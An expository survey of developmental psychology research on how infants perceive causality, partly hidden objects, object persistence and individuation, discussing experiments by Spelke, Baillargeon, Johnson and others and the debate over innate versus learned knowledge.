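Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) describe a contact principle that infants seem to hold: objects influence each other's motion when, and only when, they touch. Shadows break this principle, because a shadow moves when the lamp moves without touching it. People can also influence each other's motion without touching, and infants allow for this. When Spelke, Ann Phillips and Amanda Woodward repeated Ball's experiment with people in place of objects, six-month-olds did not look longer when one person started moving without being touched by the other.

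So infants consider what kind of thing is moving as well as how it moves. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* describes an experiment by Yuyan Luo and colleagues in which five-month-olds saw a box either move by itself or move only when a hand pushed it. The infants were surprised when the box later reversed direction, stayed still after being hit, or hung in the air when released, but only if they had not seen it move by itself. Infants can learn this about an object in a few showings. In *Infants' Rapid Learning About Self-Propelled Objects*, Markson and Spelke (2006) showed sixteen seven-month-olds one wind-up animal that walked across a stage and another that a hand moved. When both toys then stood still, the infants looked at the walker for 16 seconds and at the other for 11.5, apparently waiting for the walker to move. The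 learning was less reliable with unfamiliar objects that had no face or limbs.

Infants also have ideas about which things can cause movement. In Leslie's *Infant perception of a manual pick-up event*, 28-week-olds who had watched a hand pick up an object noticed when a gap appeared between the two, but they did not notice the same change when an inanimate object took the hand's place. Saxe and Carey report that when a beanbag flew out of a box, infants of seven and ten months expected to find something like a hand inside and looked longer at an inert object. Infants of nine and a half months accepted a furry puppet with eyes as readily as a hand, although they had never seen it throw anything.

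Michotte thought that people first see causes in movement and later extend the idea to other changes, such as a lamp lighting. Paul Muentener and Carey tested this on eight-month-olds in *Infants' causal representations of state change events* (2010). A toy train or a hand passed behind a screen, and a box on the other side fell to pieces. With the screen removed, infants who had seen the train did not care whether it touched the box. Those who had seen the hand looked longer when it stopped short and the box still collapsed. When the box stayed whole, they looked longer if the hand had touched it, so they were not merely expecting hands to reach their targets.

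Leslie explains this whole pattern by proposing that infants have a primitive notion of force. *A Theory of Agency* describes an agent as a kind of object with an internal and renewable source of energy, whereas inert things only receive force and pass it on. This would explain why the red brick's role matters in a launching film, why a self-moving box can withstand a blow, and why a hand is a better thrower than a toy train. The idea is economical, but the evidence fits one that assumes less almost as well. Infants could sort things into those that move themselves and those that don't, and learn what to expect of each, without representing anything that passes between them.

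The same evidence counts against Michotte's view that all causal ideas come from seeing launching. If he were right, there should be an age at which infants see causes in collisions but take no account of what the colliding things are, and Saxe and Carey found no such age. They also found no evidence that the perception of launching is innate, since the first solid results came from babies who already had six months of experience. They left open the possibility that babies first get the idea of cause elsewhere, for example from the effort of moving things themselves, and then learn to apply it to collisions.

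### What babies learn by acting

The French philosopher Maine de Biran had argued in the early nineteenth century that a being who had never made an effort could watch one billiard ball push another and have no idea of a cause. White holds a modern version of this view. When people push something, they feel themselves acting and the object resisting, so they come to see collisions as an active object affecting a passive one. This explains why viewers ignore the red square's part in stopping the black one.

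Sticky mittens, which are covered in Velcro so that light toys stick to them, allow a direct test with babies who cannot yet pick things up. In 2012 David Rakison and Lauren Krogh gave one group of infants aged four and a half months a session with these mittens and another group a session with mittens that did not stick. Afterwards, only the infants who had moved objects themselves responded to launching events as causal, almost two months earlier than Cohen and Amsel's infants had. In a second experiment, the benefit did not extend to events with objects unlike those the infants had handled.

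Since the infants were assigned to groups at random, the practice must have caused the difference between them. Moving toys may have taught them the idea of a cause, or it may have led them to watch those particular toys more closely and so brought out an ability they already had. Their failure with unfamiliar objects fits the second explanation slightly better, because an infant who had learned what a cause is should recognise one with other objects too.

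Evidence from younger infants without such practice makes the strong form of de Biran's claim hard to accept. Liu and colleagues (2019) showed three-month-olds a person reaching for an object. When the object changed on contact with the hand, the infants looked longer if the reach had been needlessly roundabout. This difference disappeared when a small gap and a short delay separated the hand from the change. So infants who could not yet grasp anything already linked an action to the effect it produced on contact. After three months of kicking, sucking and waving their arms, they had some experience of acting, but none of picking things up. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, accordingly date sensitivity to contact to three months and a rich understanding of causal collisions to six.

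Toddlers can also test a cause by trying it, but they don't always do so. In 2010 Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues showed children a block that slid by itself into a base, after which a toy wired to the base came on. Two-year-olds learned the sequence well enough to look towards the toy in advance. But when the children pushed the block themselves, four-year-olds looked to see whether the toy would start and two-year-olds did not. Two-year-olds did look if a person had moved the block, if the objects touched directly, or if the experimenter described the event in causal words.

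This is a problem for theories, such as Gopnik's, in which children infer causes from which events go together, whatever the events are, because a reliable sequence should then have been enough. *Mind the Gap* describes a follow-up in which a screen hid the place where block and base would meet. Toddlers paid attention to whether the two had touched only if an agent might have set the block moving or the experimenter had said that the block could make the toy go. In *Giving the Giggles*, the outcome was a puppet's laughter instead of a light, and toddlers did produce the sequence themselves after watching it, even when the block had moved by itself. They did not do so when the puppet had no way of knowing that the block had moved. Toddlers may therefore be held back with physical events because they expect contact and a hidden wire looks like action at a distance, whereas a person can be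 made to laugh without being touched.

An event with no visible cause can also prompt toddlers to look for one. In *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, two-year-olds saw a toy light up either by itself or after an experimenter acted on it. Nobody had pressed a nearby button. The children were more likely to try the button, and to look to the toy for the result, when the toy had lit up by itself.

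## From 1983: learning to see partly hidden objects

Michotte's launching displays kept both squares in full view, but in most real scenes some objects partly cover others. To study that situation, he and his colleagues repeatedly covered and uncovered the middle of a figure that was almost a triangle. Adults kept seeing a simple triangle whenever the cover was in place, although they knew the figure's true shape. As with launching, the strong impression in adults does not show whether they had to learn it. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, investigated this question in infants of about four months.

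### The rod and the block

In their main experiment, a black rod slid from side to side behind a wooden block that hid its middle, so infants saw only the two ends, moving together. After habituation, the researchers took the block away and alternately showed a complete rod and a broken rod, each moving as before. The broken rod was two pieces with a gap where the block had been, so it more closely matched what had been visible. Infants who had perceived two separate pieces should therefore have found the broken rod familiar and looked longer at the complete one, while infants who had perceived a single rod should have looked longer at the broken one.

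When the broken rod first appeared, the sixteen infants looked at it for 32.2 seconds longer than on their last habituation trial, compared with an increase of 0.6 seconds for the complete rod. Another sixteen infants had habituated to a display in which the top end moved and the bottom end stayed still. Their looking rose by about eight seconds for each rod, so the broken rod was not simply more interesting. For half of the infants in the main group, two separate pieces had been moving behind the block, so no subtle sign of a whole rod could explain the result.

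The infants relied on the movement. When the rod stood still, they looked equally at both test rods, even though its ends were the same colour and lined up. They might have ignored the rod and watched only the block, so Kellman and Spelke tested another group with rod pieces whose gap was wider than the block. These infants looked longer at the pieces than at the complete rod, so they had noticed the ends. The researchers concluded that babies see a stationary rod continue behind the block but have no definite impression of how it continues, and compared this with an adult's sense of the room behind their own head.

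Infants also showed no preference when the block moved along with the rod, or when only the block moved. But they saw one object when the top part was the black rod and the bottom part was a speckled red shape, out of line with it, as long as the two moved together. Ten adults also judged these parts to be connected, but with less confidence than for any other display they saw as a single object. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) moved the infants as well, in a chair. Infants still saw one rod when it moved with the chair, even though its image stayed in the same place in their field of view. They did not see one rod when only the chair moved, which made the image shift. Infants must therefore register that the rod itself is moving through the room.

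Kellman and Spelke thought these findings counted against two older theories. The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century held that the nervous system organises what people see into the simplest available pattern, and a straight stationary rod is a simple pattern. Piaget's account requires babies to act on objects, which four-month-olds can barely do. Kellman and Spelke proposed that infants have an unlearned conception that the world is made of coherent things that move as units. Their evidence fits that proposal, but infants could also have learned this by four months.

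### Newborns see two pieces

In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues gave the test to newborns and got the opposite result. After watching the partly hidden rod, newborns looked longer at the complete rod than at the two separate pieces. This is stronger evidence than no preference would have been, because the babies had evidently noticed and remembered the two pieces.

They might still have missed that the rod was behind the block. In Slater's display the two were only about four millimetres apart, perhaps too little for a newborn to see. If the rod and block looked like one flat layer, there was nothing hidden to fill in. Slater and Scott Johnson, who doubted that newborns see whole objects, joined Kellman and Spelke to check this. Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1994), in *The Role of Three-dimensional Depth Cues in Infants' Perception*, put the block 15 centimetres in front of the rod, and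 sixteen newborns again preferred the complete rod. Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1996), in *Newborn Infant's Perception of Partly Occluded Objects*, then made the task easier, with a block about half as tall and a dotted background that the rod covered and uncovered as it moved. Thirteen of sixteen newborns looked more at the complete rod, which took 66% of their looking time. Another 22 babies fell asleep, cried or fussed. Newly hatched chicks do complete partly hidden shapes, so some animals have this ability much earlier than humans.

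The conception could still be innate if newborns have a built-in rule that parts moving together belong together, but cannot yet see the shared movement. Brain cells that respond to the direction of movement may not start working in humans until the second month. In 2006 Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found a display that seemed to avoid this problem. The visible ends of their rod jumped between two positions every half second instead of sliding, and newborns looked longer at the broken rod, as four-month-olds do. Spelke takes this as a sign that newborns track objects with the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old part of the brain beneath the cortex.

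Johnson, Davidow and colleagues (2008), in *Development of Perceptual Completion Originates in Information Acquisition*, give three reasons to doubt it. Newborns can detect smooth movement, so it is unclear why only jumps should help them. Nobody has shown that infants see a jumping shape as one thing travelling through space. Older infants need a textured background to see one rod in displays on a screen, but Valenza's background was plain black. These are good reasons for caution, but they do not explain why the newborns preferred the broken rod, which should have been familiar if they saw only the visible pieces.

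### From two months to four

Newborns and four-month-olds respond in opposite ways to the ordinary display, so something must change in between. In *Young Infants' Perception of Object Unity in Two-Dimensional Displays* (1995), Johnson and Náñez showed infants the rod and block on a computer screen. Four-month-olds looked at the broken rod for 16 seconds on average and at the complete one for 8. Two-month-olds looked equally long at both. When Johnson and Richard Aslin made the block narrower, or cut gaps in it so that more of the rod was visible, two-month-olds also looked longer at the broken rod.

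Both sides could explain this. On the core knowledge view, a wide block makes it harder for a young baby to notice that the two ends are moving together, and a baby who does notice will see one rod. On what Johnson (2004) calls the constructivist view, young babies notice the movement but cannot yet combine it with the position and slant of the ends to see a single object. In *Development of Perceptual Completion in Infancy*, Johnson set out to test the two views against each other.

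He showed two-month-olds a rod behind a narrow block, the same rod behind a wide block, or a rod whose bottom half was out of line with the top. Only the infants who saw the aligned rod behind the narrow block then looked longer at the broken rod. The others tended to look longer at the complete one, as newborns do. In a further test, other two-month-olds could tell in all three displays whether the rod's ends moved together or in opposite directions. So an inability to detect the movement probably doesn't explain why some infants failed to see one rod. Four-month-olds saw one rod behind the wide block but still showed no preference after seeing the misaligned rod.

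That last result is hard to reconcile with the result for the speckled red shape, which was also out of line with the rod it moved with. Infants may have had more information about depth in Kellman and Spelke's experiment, which used solid objects, than in Johnson's, which used a flat screen. Johnson and his co-authors later saw that the movement test also had a weakness, because an infant could tell the displays apart by where the two ends were at a given moment, without seeing which way they were going.

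### Where babies look

Researchers can also study what changes by recording what babies look at. Johnson and Johnson (2000) found that two-month-olds looked mostly at the top of a partly hidden object, and that this bias was gone by three and a half months. A baby who seldom looks at the lower end of a rod has little chance to connect it with the upper end.

Johnson, Slemmer and Amso (2004), in *Where Infants Look Determines How They See*, tracked the eye movements of sixteen three-month-olds while they habituated to the rod and a wide block. Afterwards the infants as a group had no preference, but nine looked longer at the broken rod and seven at the complete one. During habituation, the nine directed 16% of their fixations at the visible ends of the rod, and the other seven 10%. The nine also swept their eyes across the rod's path more often. The two groups did not differ in how much they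 moved their eyes overall.

The equipment captured only about a fifth of the infants' looking, and splitting a small sample by a preference that averaged close to chance is bound to put some infants in the wrong group. It is also unclear whether babies see one rod because they look at its ends, or look at its ends because they already see one rod. The researchers listed both possibilities, so their conclusion that early object concepts are not innate goes further than the data.

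The 2008 study compared this explanation with the one based on movement by testing both on the same twenty infants, aged about two to three months. Each infant did four tasks in one day. They watched the rod and block while a camera tracked their eyes, followed small moving toys, took the usual test with the complete and broken rods, and saw pairs of moving dot patterns, which measured whether they could tell directions of movement apart. How an infant scanned the rod and block strongly predicted whether that infant saw one rod, while sensitivity to the direction of movement did not. This weakens the idea that seeing one rod depends only on motion detectors maturing. But the result is a correlation, and an infant with a generally more mature brain might be better at both scanning the display and seeing one rod.

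### Objects that go completely out of sight

In the rod task, part of the object is always visible, but when a ball rolls completely behind a box, the infant has to connect its movement before and after it disappears. In 2003 Johnson, Gavin Bremner, Slater and others adapted the rod test to study this. Infants habituated to a ball that moved back and forth, passing behind a box in the middle of its path. The researchers then removed the box and showed the ball either travelling the whole way or disappearing and reappearing with a gap in between. Six-month-olds treated the path with the gap as new, which implies that they had seen the original path as continuous. Four-month-olds did so only if the box was narrow, and two-month-olds did not do so even then.

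A wider box hides the ball over a greater distance and for longer, so in 2005 Bremner and colleagues tested distance and time separately. Four-month-olds saw a continuous path when the ball sped up behind a wide box, so that it was out of sight only briefly, and when it slowed down behind a narrow one. A short distance or a short time is therefore enough. In 2007 the group found that four-month-olds saw two separate movements if the ball came out at a different height or angle, even when it could have bounced off something behind the box. They also did not see a straight diagonal path as continuous unless the edges of the box were at right angles to it.

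These limits are hard to reconcile with a general principle of continuity that applies to any moving object. But they need not conflict with the signs of object persistence at three and a half months, since an infant might expect a hidden ball to keep existing without being able to work out its path.

Experience can improve this quickly. Johnson, Dima Amso and Jonathan Slemmer measured how often infants moved their eyes to the far side of a box before a ball came out. Across such on-screen studies, four-month-olds looked ahead on 20% to 27% of trials, about as often as when the ball's path was random. Six-month-olds did so more often. But Johnson and colleagues report that four-month-olds who first briefly watched the ball travel with no box in the way looked ahead almost as often as six-month-olds.

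The training included no hidden objects, so the infants must have applied what they learned from a visible path to a partly hidden one. They may have acquired a stronger idea that the ball continues to exist, or they may have already expected it to persist and learned where it usually goes. Claes von Hofsten and colleagues used real objects instead of a screen and found that untrained four-month-olds looked ahead on 36% to 63% of trials, which suggests that training partly makes up for an unfamiliar kind of display.

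### What perceptual learning explains, and what it needs

Eleanor Gibson, who devised the visual cliff, held that people and animals explore their surroundings without being prompted, and that this exploration drives what they learn to perceive. Applied to the rod, her idea is that babies learn which parts of a scene are worth looking at and which relations between the parts go with a single object. This explains why babies succeed first with narrow gaps and aligned edges, then with wider gaps, and only at six to eight months with objects that do not move at all. Reasoning from the principle that things moving together are connected does not explain this order, because a baby who reasoned that way should succeed whenever it saw the parts move together.

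To learn this way, newborns must already be able to detect edges and movement, find movement interesting and remember what they have seen. Johnson notes that the visual cortex of newborn monkeys already has cells tuned to lines of a particular slant, but the connections that let distant cells with similar tuning reinforce one another mature over the following months. Those connections would help a baby see two ends of a rod as joined across a gap. They need visual input to develop fully, but this development need not be learning in Carey's sense. Part of the change between birth and four months may therefore be maturation that depends on seeing, which fits neither the nativist nor the empiricist account.

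A recent computer model suggests how little a learner might need to pick out objects. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a neural network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children, roughly as much as a child sees in three months awake. The network received one frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. To find objects, the researchers shifted a small patch of a picture and checked which other parts the network predicted would move with it. The network picked out objects about as well as several systems trained on hand-labelled pictures. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well as the full version on most tasks.

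Unlike Munakata's network, this one started from raw video, so it partly answers Carey's complaint about getting from regularities to objects. But the network learned only which parts move together. The researchers supplied the rule that such parts form one object through the way they queried the network. It also has no memory beyond two frames, so they did not test whether it keeps track of hidden things. The children who wore the cameras were at least five months old, and babies that age already see the rod as whole, which may affect where they look.

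### Gaining sight late

Age and visual experience nearly always increase together in infants, but people who are born blind and gain their sight years later have little visual experience for their age. In 2009 Yuri Ostrovsky, Pawan Sinha and colleagues described three such people in India, whom they tested soon after treatment and again later. At first, the three tended to see each patch of colour or brightness in a still picture as a separate thing, and took little notice of whether lines continued past a point where shapes overlapped. They could group the parts correctly when the shapes moved. After 10 to 18 months of seeing, they could also do this with many still pictures.

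Infants progress in the same order, using movement first and recognising stationary objects later. The three patients were well past infancy, so the order cannot depend only on a timetable in the infant brain, and people can evidently learn to use the cues in still pictures long after the age at which babies normally do. The comparison is limited because, unlike newborns, the patients had spent years handling objects and knew that things have hidden parts, but they had to learn to recognise those things by sight. Their early success with movement could reflect an innate rule that survived years of blindness, or knowledge from touch that things which move together are joined.

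## From 1985: looking-time tests of hidden objects

In Piaget's account, an object that a young baby loses sight of is "a mere image which reenters the void", and it is made anew each time it comes back. Experiments with partly hidden rods cannot test this claim, because the rods' ends stay in view. Earlier tests that avoided manual search were also inconclusive, because a baby who looks ahead along a moving toy's path, or reaches for a toy after the lights go out, may only be continuing an action already begun. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, therefore looked for an event that would seem wrong only to a viewer who thought the hidden object was still there.

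### The drawbridge

The experimenters hinged a wooden screen to the floor of a small stage. The screen lay flat towards the infant, swung through 180 degrees like a drawbridge until it lay flat on the far side, and then swung back. Twenty-one infants, aged five months and twelve days on average, watched this until their looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen, where the infants could see it until the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, after 120 degrees, and swung back. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box were not there, then swung back to reveal the box in its old place.

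The trick used two identical stages and a one-way mirror. When the screen reached the box, the experimenters switched the lights from one stage to the other, and the infants then saw the reflection of a second screen with nothing behind it. Adults who did not know about the trick noticed only a flicker. The same flicker occurred throughout habituation, so it could not make the impossible event stand out.

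The infants looked longer at the full rotation, which was familiar, on all three pairs of trials and whichever event came first. If they had forgotten the box once it was out of sight, they should have looked longer at the shorter rotation, which was new to them. The box had been out of sight for three seconds when the screen reached it, so the infants must have remembered it for at least that long. A control group of 22 other infants saw the same rotations with the box off to one side, out of the screen's way. They had no overall preference, though those who saw the full rotation first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials.

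Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, tested younger infants. Earlier control infants, who saw a box at the side, might have looked equally at both events only because they were staring at the box, so her control infants saw the two rotations with no box. The result was clear for the 24 infants aged four and a half months, half of whom were controls. For the 40 infants between three and a half and four months, it became clear only when she separated those who had habituated in six or seven trials from those who had needed more or had never reached the criterion.

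Dividing a sample after seeing the data is a good way to find patterns that are not there. She therefore repeated the experiment with 24 new infants, a Mr. Potato Head toy in place of the box, and the same dividing line. The average looking times, in seconds, were:

| Infants | Behind the screen | Full rotation | Shorter rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months | box | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months | nothing | 15.1 | 16.2 |
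| 3½ to 4 months, quick to habituate | box | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, slow to habituate | box | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, quick to habituate | toy | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, slow to habituate | toy | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The pattern held, but only about half the infants at this age showed it. Those who were slow to habituate did not, and they were fussier during the test. Baillargeon suggested that they were tired or bored.

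She left open whether object persistence is innate, as Spelke thought, or whether babies have a learning mechanism that lets them form the idea from a few observations, for example of their own hands passing in front of and behind things. Her results did rule out any explanation that relies on abilities babies develop after the third month.

### Other reasons to look at a drawbridge

Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer suspected that babies simply like to watch things move. In 1999 they ran the drawbridge experiment without habituation, and infants still looked longer at the impossible event. But infants also looked longer at a full rotation than at a 112-degree one when there was no box, and the impossible event always contains more movement than the possible one. A liking for movement would explain both results, but not why Baillargeon's infants preferred the full rotation only when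 something stood in its way. Habituation may have made the full rotation less interesting to her control group, but it should then have done the same for the infants who saw a box.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered a different explanation. Infants who have not finished taking in an event often want to see more of it, and prefer something new only once they know the event well. If many infants reached the test before they had fully taken in the full rotation, they would look longer at the impossible event because it repeated that rotation.

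Bogartz and colleagues expressed this as a sum. Looking time starts from a general level *L*. It rises by *CS* if the screen moves differently from the way it moved in habituation, and falls by *CS* if it moves the same way. It changes by *CB* in the same manner according to whether the presence of the box has changed. Finally, it rises by *P* if the event is impossible and falls by *P* if it is possible. For an infant who habituated to the full rotation without a box, this gives

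impossible event: *L − CS + CB + P*

possible event: *L + CS + CB − P*

The difference in looking time between the impossible and possible events is *2P − 2CS*. Infants look longer at the impossible event if it surprises them (a positive *P*) or if they prefer the familiar movement (a negative *CS*). The 1985 experiment measured only the difference, so it could not separate these two effects.

To separate the two, they habituated 36 infants to one of three events: the full rotation alone, the possible event or the impossible event. Every infant then saw all three events and the short rotation without a box. Changes in the screen and the box accounted well for the looking times, and adding *P* barely improved the fit. Infants habituated to the impossible event did not take longer to lose interest in it, which is unexpected if it kept surprising them. Those habituated to the full rotation alone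 looked at the impossible event for 13.9 seconds and the possible one for 18.7 seconds. This is the reverse of the 1985 result, although a difference of that size could be chance in a group of twelve.

In a second experiment, 52 infants saw a rotation either three or seven times before the test. After three showings they looked longer at the familiar rotation, and after seven at the new one. Infants shown the full rotation therefore looked longer at the impossible event after three showings and at the possible event after seven. Thomas Schilling independently reproduced the original drawbridge result, then reversed it by familiarising infants with the shorter rotation.

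These experiments show that familiarity can produce the drawbridge result, but not that it did so in 1987. In the critics' own model, looking times for the two rotations differ by *−2CS* when there is no box, which is the condition Baillargeon's control group saw. Those infants looked 1.1 seconds less at the full rotation, so *CS* was about half a second, a slight preference for novelty. With the box, infants looked 11.5 seconds longer at the full rotation, which makes *P* about 6.3 seconds. This calculation assumes that a new box does not itself make infants prefer a familiar movement. That could be wrong, because a box gives them more to take in, but the critics' model makes the same assumption.

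The younger infants' results also count against the critics' explanation. If infants looked longer at the impossible event because they had not finished taking in the full rotation, the slow habituators should have looked longer, but the quick habituators did.

Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore accepted that infants remember the box but doubted that they think it persists. On their account, an infant remembers where the box was and looks longer when the screen lies flat there and the box is gone. The infant needs only this memory, not a belief about what is behind the screen while it blocks the view. This explanation is harder to rule out than a preference for movement.

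Bogartz and colleagues acknowledged that Karen Wynn's 1992 study was the hardest for them to explain. Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it with a screen, and let them see a hand add a second doll. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer at one doll than at two. Nothing rotates in this display, and infants who only compared it with the first scene should have found a single doll familiar.

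Other measures have provided less evidence of early object persistence. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020), in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm*, used pupil size, which tends to increase when something unexpected happens, and found that 18-month-olds kept track of hidden objects but ten-month-olds apparently did not. Yet ten-month-olds lift cloths to get hidden toys, so they must have some grasp of object persistence. Either pupil size does not reveal it at that age, or babies do not always keep track of hidden things they have no reason to want.

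### Falling balls

The drawbridge tests persistence and solidity together, because an infant needs both expectations to find the impossible event strange. In *Origins of knowledge*, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992) tested which expectations about motion infants have and which they lack. In one experiment, four-month-olds saw a ball drop behind a screen, which then rose to show the ball on the floor. When the infants had lost interest, the researchers placed a shelf across the ball's path and dropped the ball again. The infants looked longer when the ball was on the floor beneath the shelf, where they were used to seeing it, than when it was on the shelf. Infants in a control group saw the same two final scenes after possible events, which ruled out the scenes themselves as the cause.

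Four-month-olds looked longer when a ball ended up below a gap too narrow for it to fit through. At two and a half months, infants looked longer when a rolling ball came to rest beyond a barrier than when it stopped against the near side.

The same method gave a different result for gravity and inertia. When the researchers took away the surface that had stopped the falling ball, four-month-olds looked no longer at the ball hanging in midair at its old height than at the ball on a lower surface. In a further study, six-month-olds looked no longer at a rolling ball that seemed to have stopped just after it went behind the screen, with nothing to stop it, than at the ball resting against an obstacle farther on. If anything, they preferred the second scene, which was new to them.

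Spelke conceded that these were not compelling violations of inertia, since a ball can slow down through friction or bounce back. Infants' failure with gravity also depended on the test, because infants of about the same age did react to a box left in midair in full view.

Infants succeeded on these tests in the opposite order from what their actions suggest. Two-month-olds follow a moving object with their eyes along a smooth path, and when infants begin to reach, at about four months, they aim ahead of the object, so they act as though they know about inertia. Yet they keep following the expected path after the object has stopped in full view, and when they start to search, they look in places it could not have reached without jumping or passing through something.

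Spelke concluded that actions are a poor guide to what infants know. She also found the same order in adults. People asked to draw the path of an object dropped from a moving carrier make mistakes about inertia, but she found no published case of anyone drawing a path that had a gap or passed through another solid object.

### From the contrast to innate principles

In *Initial knowledge* (1994), Spelke proposed that infants reason about lifeless objects using the principles of contact, continuity (which in this version includes solidity) and cohesion. Cohesion means that a moving object stays in one piece and keeps its boundaries. She argued that all three principles are innate.

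Spelke reasoned that a learner who began from appearances should grasp gravity before continuity, because babies see things fall every day but lose sight of objects every time their eyes move. Yet no object of ordinary size ever breaks continuity, whereas a balloon rises and a lamp hangs from the ceiling. She inferred that infants begin with what is most reliably true rather than what is most obvious. Natural selection could produce such knowledge, and she did not see how a baby's own experience could.

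A statistical learner might produce the same order, though, because regularities without exceptions are the easiest to learn from exposure. A baby sees solid things stop other solid things whenever a cup stands on a table. Spelke would reply that babies can't observe continuity directly, since they never see an object while it is behind a screen. The strength of that reply depends on how much a baby can learn from seeing objects reappear. Munakata's network learned to keep a trace of a hidden ball from such reappearances alone.

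Spelke's other argument, which does not depend on the order in which infants pass the tests, is that babies must divide a scene into objects before they can learn how objects behave. To learn that unsupported objects fall, for example, a baby must recognise that the thing that lost its support is the thing that fell, and that the shelf is something else. Spelke thought that infants divide the scene with the same principles they use to reason about objects, by grouping surfaces that hold together, move on connected paths and can be pushed. If so, they could not have learned the principles by watching objects, because they would need the principles to perceive objects.

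This is the stronger of the two arguments, but it holds only if infants have no other way to start learning about objects. The network trained on video from children's head cameras made some progress without starting from any principle about objects. Newborns apparently see two rod pieces as separate, so they seem to lack part of what they would need from the start if the argument were right.

Spelke also expected children to keep these principles whatever they learned later, because ordinary experience never contradicts them. Something that broke them, such as a shadow, would not count as an object, so it would not be evidence against them. Similarly, an adult who finds that a machine moves what looks like a person concludes that it is a robot, not that some people lack choice.

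### One principle of persistence

In *Innate Ideas Revisited* (2008), Baillargeon argued that Spelke's principles of continuity and cohesion both follow from a single, stronger principle of persistence, that objects persist, as they are, through time and space. An object that turned from green to red behind a screen would satisfy Spelke's principles, because it would still have moved on one connected path and stayed in one piece. But it would violate persistence just as much as an object that vanished. The same is true of an object that grew, shrank or changed shape without breaking apart.

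Breaking apart is a violation on both views, and infants do seem to lose track of things that come apart. Ten- and twelve-month-olds who watch an experimenter put one cracker in one container and two in another usually crawl to the container with two. But in 2008 Erik Cheries and colleagues found that babies chose at random if they had seen the experimenter make the two by splitting a single cracker. Infants also expect sand and liquids to behave differently from solid objects. *Physics for infants* (Hespos and vanMarle, 2012) reviews the evidence on all three.

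The two views differ over changes of appearance. In *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998), infants of four and a half months saw a green ball go behind one edge of a screen and a red box come out at the other. For some infants the screen was wide enough to hide both objects at once, and for others it was too narrow. The infants who saw the narrow screen looked longer. They may have thought that there were two objects, which could not both fit behind the screen, or that one object had changed into another. In either case, they expected the ball not to turn into a box.

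Wilcox (1999), in *Object individuation*, then varied one feature at a time. Infants reacted to a change of shape or size at four and a half months, of pattern at seven and a half months, and of colour only at eleven and a half. This order fits poorly with a principle that should cover every property equally. On Spelke's view, infants could be learning, feature by feature, which properties of things stay the same.

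Baillargeon had met a similar difficulty with continuity. Infants of two and a half months look longer when a toy mouse passes behind two separate screens without appearing in the space between them. They do not look longer when a strip joins the screens at the top or bottom and the mouse fails to appear in the remaining opening, where it should be just as visible. An infant with a principle of continuity should notice such an obvious violation.

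Baillargeon (2001) reconciled the two by proposing that infants apply the principle only to the details they include in their picture of an event, and that very young infants include few. They might register that the mouse is behind a screen but not the shape of the screen's edge. This account is testable, even though any failure could be attributed to missing information. Infants who are led to notice the missing detail should detect the violation immediately, without having to learn that such events are impossible.

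Teresa Wilcox and Catherine Chapa reported a result of this kind in 2004. They first showed infants of seven and a half months cups of one colour pounding a peg and cups of another colour pouring salt, so that colour predicted what a cup would do. The infants then treated a change of colour behind the narrow screen as a violation, four months earlier than usual. A few short demonstrations can hardly have taught them that objects keep their colours, so they must already have expected this and lacked only a reason to attend to colour. The result favours Baillargeon's account over the view that infants learn separately for each feature that it lasts. It does not show that the expectation is innate, because by that age infants have seen many things keep their colours.

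### One object or two

Wilcox's experiments also bear on object individuation, or how infants decide how many objects they have seen. Infants first rely on the paths objects take. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) had infants of about four months watch an object go behind one screen and an identical object come out from behind a second, with nothing crossing the space between. The infants later looked longer at a display of one object than at a display of two, so they had taken the event to involve two. When the object did appear between the screens, they took the event to involve one. Changes of speed did not affect how many objects they inferred, in line with the weak evidence for inertia.

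Wilcox and Schweinle (2003), in *Infants' use of speed information to individuate objects in occlusion events*, note that even infants of two and a half months infer a second object from a break in the path. Speed is a less certain cue, because when an object goes behind a wide screen and one comes out of the other side at once, it might be a second object or the same one moving faster.

When the paths of objects do not show how many there are, infants have to rely on what the objects look like. In 1996 Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a duck that came out from one side of a screen and went back behind it, and then a ball that did the same on the other side. When the screen came down to reveal only one of them, the infants were not surprised, but they expected two objects if they had seen the duck and the ball side by side at the start. Twelve-month-olds expected two even without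 first seeing them together.

Xu and Carey concluded that infants first have a general concept of an object, telling objects apart by position and path, and later acquire concepts of particular kinds such as duck and ball. Learning words may help. Xu later found that nine-month-olds succeeded when the experimenter called one toy "a duck" and the other "a ball", but not when she called both "a toy".

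These results seem to conflict with Wilcox's finding that four-and-a-half-month-olds told a ball from a box. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, attributed the difference to the demands of the task. With the narrow screen, infants only have to judge whether one continuing event makes sense. In tests where the screen comes down, they have to recall an event that has ended, work out how many objects were in it and compare that number with a new scene.

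Baillargeon's group later attributed the failures to a conflict between two separate systems. *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* (2024) describes an object-file system, which keeps a record of each object and its features, and a physical-reasoning system, which represents the kind of event and predicts its outcome. If one system registers a single object and the other infers two, the infant has no clear expectation about the number.

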